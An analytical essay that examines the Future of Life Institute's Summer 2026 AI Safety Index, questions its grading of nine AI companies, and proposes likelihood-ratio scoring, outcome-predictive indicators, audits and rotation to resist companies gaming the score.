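For its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3 from company documents, news reports, outside tests and a questionnaire, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts graded the nine companies, each only in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged each company's grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

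| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades. The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its results text but a C in its table. The table seems to round every score down, so xAI gets an F for a score only 0.05 below a D−.

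The five companies that answered the questionnaire also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a score, because it gives reviewers more to credit and is one of the 37 indicators. Both are probably true, and readers can't separate the two effects using the Index.

Sorting the indicators by what a company must do to score well gives a different picture from the six domains:

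| Kind of evidence | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 14 | The four parts of a safety framework, whistleblowing policies, signatures on voluntary codes, leaders' remarks on extreme risks |
| Documented practice | 14 | Tests for dangerous abilities, rewards for reported flaws, watermarks, safety research |
| Costly conduct | 4 | Limits on military work, legal structure, treatment of employees who speak up, positions on safety laws |
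| Results | 5 | Four sets of benchmark tests, the record of serious incidents |

A few indicators could go in another row. Incident reporting, for example, covers both what a company has promised and what it has done. But only about a quarter of the indicators concern costly conduct or results, which a company can't easily improve by writing a document. All five results indicators belong to one domain, so together they account for at most a sixth of the overall score.

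### "Revealed behavior"

One of the institute's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It supports this mainly with leaders' public remarks and the companies' positions on AI laws. The evidence is much better for OpenAI than for the other two.

In 2023 Sam Altman urged US senators to require federal licenses and outside audits. That same year, OpenAI lobbied EU officials against strict obligations for general models such as GPT-4. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, objecting to outside evaluations and incident reporting, among other things, and in 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The 2025 remark could reflect a change of mind, but the EU lobbying can't, because it happened the same year as his Senate testimony. However, OpenAI endorsed Illinois's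 audit law in 2026. The reviewers also criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 53, although the evidence they received lists "no public stance" on that bill. That evidence does quote a letter in which OpenAI asked California's governor to align state rules with federal ones.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Google, which owns DeepMind, opposed SB 1047, and industry groups that represent Google opposed SB 53 and the Illinois law. Hassabis may have no say in Google's lobbying, in which case the gap between his statements and Google's conduct is evidence of his limited authority rather than of insincerity. A trade group's position is also weaker evidence than Google's own, since Google is only one of its members.

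The legislative evidence against xAI is even weaker. Its owner, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047, and the company then took no public position on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois law, which is not the same as opposing them. A more serious mismatch is between Musk's testimony to a jury that AI "could kill us all" and xAI's apparent lack of a safety team.

The institute calls the three companies' messages "reassuring," which hardly describes Musk's. It also leaves Anthropic off its list, although it reports that Dario Amodei's warnings grew sharper while the company weakened its commitments. A small gap between words and conduct can mean that a company promises little and does little. Mistral, which finished last, has almost no gap. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismisses many warnings about extreme risks as "distraction tactics," and the company has published no safety framework.

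### Objections to the Index

Reviewers choose their own weights, so two of them could grade the same evidence differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ average came from two C+ grades or from a B+ and a D+.

Among the top four companies, none has a better letter grade in any domain than a company ranked above it, so almost any weighting of the six domains would leave their order unchanged. A different weighting could more easily change the order further down, where Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by a hundredth of a point and xAI, which finished behind both, did better than either on risk assessment.

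Critics can also object to the sponsor. TIME notes that the institute ran the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large-scale AI training. Two indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its questionnaire and the other for endorsing its October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reject such a ban and still test its models carefully. But Z.ai received a D− even though its chief executive signed the statement. Reviewers who share the institute's concerns would also tend to lower every company's grade, which affects the ranking less than the grades themselves. Because the institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, skeptics can grade the companies themselves.

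The reward for disclosure is a harder problem. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' reports are truthful. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, criticized Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index on similar grounds. GPT-4 received half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although, in EleutherAI's view, OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built the model.

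Mistral told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. It added that there is also a risk in letting a few companies decide in private what is safe. The complaint about the index has some merit, because one indicator covers how well a company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, and stopping them is nearly impossible once the weights are public. But openness doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or answering a questionnaire. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have also released the weights of many models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

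Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a rival scorecard called AI Lab Watch, writes in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he sees the site mostly as a collection of information, though he thinks its scores are much better than nothing. A reader asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 percent was supposed to mean. Neither AI Lab Watch's percentages nor the Index's grades are defined so that later events could prove them wrong.

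### Scoring with likelihood ratios

A probability has a clear meaning if it refers to something definite. An observer could estimate the probability that a developer gives safety real priority, defined here as being willing to postpone a major launch by a month if its own tests reveal a serious danger.

Each piece of evidence then gets a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if safety has real priority than if it has not:

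likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if safety has priority / probability of the evidence if it has not

The observer starts with odds, multiplies them by each ratio, and converts the result back:

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

Suppose an observer knows nothing about a developer and starts at even odds, or 1. The developer has published a safety framework, has once accepted a costly delay for safety, and has opposed a law requiring audits. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

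| Evidence | If safety has priority | If it has not | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 50% |
| Published a framework | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| Accepted a costly delay | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 83% |
| Opposed an audit law | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 67% |

The framework is weak evidence of commitment, because most companies publish one whatever their priorities. Finding no framework would be stronger evidence, because in this example only 5 percent of committed companies lack one, compared with 20 percent of the others. That would multiply the odds that the company is committed by 0.25, reducing an even chance to 20 percent.

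These figures depend on which companies the observer is considering. Chinese developers make fewer voluntary commitments, which the institute suggests may partly reflect how regulation works there. If only 30 percent of committed Chinese developers and 20 percent of the others published a framework, the absence of one would multiply the odds of commitment by about 0.88 and leave the probability at 47 percent. Applying the American ratio to a Chinese company would therefore be a serious mistake.

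### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose the developer has also signed an international pledge to publish a safety framework. Suppose too that nine in ten companies with a framework sign the pledge, whether or not they give safety priority, and that no companies without one do. Once the observer knows about the framework, the signature adds no information about whether the developer gives safety priority, so its ratio is 0.90 / 0.90, or 1.

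An observer who overlooked this would calculate the signature's ratio separately, get 1.19 again, and raise the final probability from 67 to 71 percent. The error is small for one pledge, but ten treated as independent would raise the probability to 92 percent, even though the company had done nothing since publishing its framework.

The AI Safety Index could count a company's signature on a voluntary commitment twice. Its reviewers gave companies without a safety framework some credit in the safety-framework domain for signing such commitments, and the information-sharing domain has its own indicators for signatures.

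An observer needs to estimate how much more probable the new evidence is if the organization is committed to safety than if it is not, *given everything already counted*. For example, if a company delayed a launch because of a promise in its framework, the delay still counts as evidence beyond the promise itself, since many companies would have broken the promise, but a press release about the delay adds nothing further.

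### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Changing one or two of the invented numbers shows how firm the 67 percent is:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave out the framework | 63% |
| Start at a probability of 25 percent instead of 50 | 40% |
| Companies that give safety no priority accept such a delay 20 percent of the time, not 10 | 50% |
| Companies that give safety priority oppose such a law 50 percent of the time, not 30 | 77% |
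| Make both of the changes to the delay and the law | 63% |

An honest report would give a range, perhaps 40 to 77 percent, and identify the assumptions behind it. This makes disagreements easier to resolve than a grade does. Two analysts who assign a company 50 and 77 percent can find out whether they disagree about the delay or about the law. If they disagree about the delay, they can look for records showing whether the model was ready to launch.

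Selective publicity also affects the numbers, because a company will announce a delay that makes it look responsible and keep quiet about the delays it refused. The observer should therefore ask how likely a company with no special concern for safety is to have at least one delay to announce, a chance that grows with every model it releases. If such a company has a 10 percent chance of accepting a delay for any given model, its chance of at least one delay in six releases is 47 percent. For a committed company with a 40 percent chance per model, the figure is 95 percent. The ratio between the two companies' chances therefore falls from 4 for a single release to about 2 for six.

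Treating commitment as yes or no is also a simplification. An observer can instead use several levels, such as willingness to give up a week, a month or a year, but this requires more estimates.

### Talk minus walk

Business researchers have a simpler method for comparing words with conduct, which they have applied to thousands of companies. They rank companies by how much they talk about something, rank them again by what they do about it, and subtract:

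talk-minus-walk score = percentile for talk − percentile for conduct

A company in the 90th percentile for talk and the 40th for conduct scores +50, which suggests that it exaggerates. A negative score suggests that a company does more than it advertises.

*Diversity Washing* (Baker, Larcker and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to what US public companies wrote about diversity from 2008 to 2021. It measured talk by counting terms such as "ethnicity" and "pay equity" in about 1.4 million financial filings. It measured conduct by the share of each company's US employees who were women or not white, which a data company had estimated from names and locations in online profiles. The resulting dataset had 47,334 observations, each covering one company in one year.

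Companies' talk about diversity grew fivefold over the period, while their workforces changed only modestly. Companies with more diverse workforces talked about diversity slightly more, but workforce diversity explained less than 1 percent of the differences in how much companies talked about it.

Baker and colleagues call a company a "diversity washer" if it ranks higher among companies for talking about diversity than for having a diverse workforce. About half of all companies are washers in any year, and this would be true even if nobody exaggerated, because the score only compares companies with one another. If every company doubled its talk about diversity, no score would change. The score can therefore identify unusual companies but can't measure how honest an industry is. Workforce diversity also depends partly on where a company hires and what it makes, so it is an imperfect measure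 of commitment.

Conduct that went into neither ranking is a better test of the score. Washers had about 38 percent higher odds of a penalty for discrimination in the same year, after adjustment for size, profitability and similar differences. Such penalties were rare, so this means roughly 3.0 percent of washers were penalized, compared with 2.2 percent of other companies. Baker and colleagues also report more violations by washers in the two years after a company received its score, but do not give the figures. They found more violations in the two years before as well, so the score may simply identify companies that have long been poor employers.

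If the talk had expressed sincere plans, the workforces should have become more diverse. Instead, after three years, the share of women and non-white people among washers' junior employees was about 1.4 percentage points lower than at otherwise comparable companies. Across the whole workforce, the difference was less than a tenth of a point after one year.

Many of the results disappear when Baker and colleagues compare each company only with itself in other years. As with the German survey of privacy concerns, a measure that distinguishes between companies may not detect a change within one of them.

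Two major rating firms gave the washers *better* scores for social and environmental responsibility, and funds that invest on those grounds held more of the washers' shares. Both rating firms rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Anyone who grades AI developers mainly from the developers' own documents risks the same result.

### When talk does predict conduct

What companies say sometimes matches what they later do. Dzielinski, Eugster and colleagues, in *Do firms walk the climate talk?*, studied what managers around the world said about climate change in calls with investors. When managers mentioned the subject more than their company's exposure to it would explain, the company's carbon dioxide emissions tended to change more favorably in the following years.

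After the 2015 Paris climate agreement, managers' answers to questions still predicted emissions, but their prepared remarks no longer did, apparently because climate had become a standard part of the script. An answer to an unexpected question is harder to prepare and may depend on whether the manager has dealt with the problem. This is a reason to give more weight to an AI executive's answers to a well-informed legislator than to the executive's opening statement. In a later version of the study, Dzieliński and colleagues (2024) add that the credibility of climate talk depends on whether the technology to cut emissions exists and on the institutions around the company.

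Researchers disagree about how well companies' conduct matched a broader pledge. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, declared that companies exist to serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) found no evidence that signatories practiced this before or after signing. But *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and that they had higher ratings for social and environmental responsibility, both at the time and later.

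The ratings are weak support because they came from Refinitiv, one of the two firms whose scores favored the diversity washers. Leaving Russia is better evidence because it could cost a company money and required more than rewriting a report. But large consumer brands also faced public pressure to leave, and a pledge that only slightly predicts a decision should get a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1.

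### An indicator should predict later conduct

These studies suggest that any indicator of commitment to safety should help predict a company's later actions, preferably ones it has a reason to avoid. An indicator that doesn't do this may still describe a useful practice, but it shouldn't influence an estimate of the company's priorities.

Researchers could also use the test to replace invented likelihood ratios with measured ones. Suppose they follow 80 specific safety promises by AI developers, and the developers keep 60 and break 20. Before the outcomes were known, the researchers had recorded whether each company allowed outside audits and whether it had published a safety framework:

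| Indicator | Present before the 60 kept promises | Present before the 20 broken ones | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | 30 (50%) | 4 (20%) | 2.5 |
| Published framework | 57 (95%) | 18 (90%) | 1.06 |

In this invented sample, audits would deserve real weight and frameworks almost none. The researchers would have to allow for the small number of companies, since 80 promises from ten developers are much less informative than one promise from each of 80 developers. They should also register their predictions in advance, to avoid choosing whichever indicator happened to fit the results.

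Nobody has tested the AI Safety Index in this way, but FAR.AI has since estimated the cost of breaking four companies' safeguards, in work published after the reviewers had their evidence. The estimates put the companies in the same order as their Index scores, except that they can't separate Anthropic from OpenAI. A random ordering of the four companies would fit the estimates one time in twelve. This match is mildly encouraging, but the reviewers had already seen other benchmark tests, and good safeguards may reflect a company's skill and wealth as much as its priorities.

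### A compact set of indicators

An outsider doesn't need 37 indicators to judge a developer. These seven cover different kinds of conduct, and most of them require something that a company can't produce just by publishing a document:

| What to measure | Source | Cost to fake | Main error | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dated, specific safety promises that the company kept on time | Saved copies of promises, release records | Low if the company chooses easy promises | Rewards unambitious promises | Anyone for public acts, an auditor for the rest |
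| Launches that the company delayed, limited or cancelled for safety, and delays that it refused | Internal decisions with dates and costs | High, since a real delay loses sales | Mistakes technical or commercial delays for safety | An auditor with access to the records |
| Safety's share of research computing power, and the requests that managers refused | Chip logs and request records | Moderate, through relabeling | Counts product work as safety | A technical auditor |
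| Days from an incident to its discovery, and from discovery to warning those affected | Incident logs and the affected organizations' records | High for warnings, since others hold copies | Misses incidents that nobody discovered | An auditor and the affected organizations |
| Cost of breaking a model's safeguards, beside a measure of its dangerous abilities | Standard attacks by outsiders | High unless the company knows the attacks | Rewards preparation for one test | Independent testers |
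| Positions on rules that would restrict the company itself | Letters, proposed amendments and lobbying records | Moderate, since a trade group can object instead | Mistakes objections to poor drafting for indifference | Legislators and journalists |
| Whether staff report that safety concerns changed recent launches | A repeated anonymous survey | Moderate, through pressure on staff | Loses critics who resign | An outside survey organization |

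The list leaves out published frameworks, signatures, and the numbers of safety employees and disclosed incidents. A framework is still essential as the source of the promises in the first row, but an organization gets no credit merely for having one.

Several rows depend on records that outsiders can't see today. An observer should mark those rows "unknown" and leave them out of the calculation rather than treat them as failures. But if a company refuses an auditor who offers to keep its secrets, the refusal is evidence with its own likelihood ratio. That ratio will be close to 1 while nearly every developer refuses, and lower once most of them have agreed.

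### What companies do once they know the score

Companies that know how outsiders judge them will try to look better. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions," and took the rise in participation as a sign that companies care. Some may care, but a company can also answer because not answering looks bad. xAI took part in every earlier edition of the survey but stopped in 2026.

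On its website, the Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort," such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. This is sensible advice for improving employee protection, but the policy becomes weaker evidence of commitment once an indifferent company can get the same credit with a little legal work. If 60 percent of committed companies and 20 percent of others had such a policy before the advice, its likelihood ratio was 3. If the shares then rise to 95 and 90 percent, the ratio falls to 1.06. The prepared remarks about climate seem to have lost their value as evidence in much the same way.

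Gaming a score means improving the indicator without improving what it was supposed to measure, for example by training a model to resist only the known attacks. A company that starts testing its models properly because it wants a better grade is not gaming the score, since it has made the models safer, whatever its motive.

Random audits make false reports riskier. Suppose a company has 50 records of launch decisions and has falsified 5. An auditor who reads 10 of them at random has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one false record, and reading 20 raises the chance to 93 percent. If the auditor visits one company in four each year and reads 10 records, the yearly chance of catching this company is about 17 percent. To deter the company, the penalty must be about six times its gain from the deception. Companies should not know in advance which records the auditor will choose.

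Scorers can also rotate their indicators. They could keep 40 tests of roughly equal difficulty and draw 10 each year after the deadline for evidence has passed. A company that had prepared for only 20 of the 40 would, on average, find 5 of those among the 10 drawn. But rotation makes it harder to compare one year with the next. The AI Safety Index kept all 35 of its previous indicators and added two, which helps readers follow trends but also lets companies know what to prepare for. Keeping a core of fixed indicators and rotating the rest would preserve some comparability while making the tests somewhat harder to predict.

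Outcome checks are the best defense against the gaming that audits and rotation miss. Every year, scorers should compare companies' earlier scores with what happened afterward, such as broken promises, slow warnings to victims and the results of new outside attacks. If the average score rises for three years but safeguards are still as easy to break as before, the companies have probably improved their paperwork more than their models. The scorers should then give less weight to the indicators that rose, even if this lowers the grade of a company that followed their advice.
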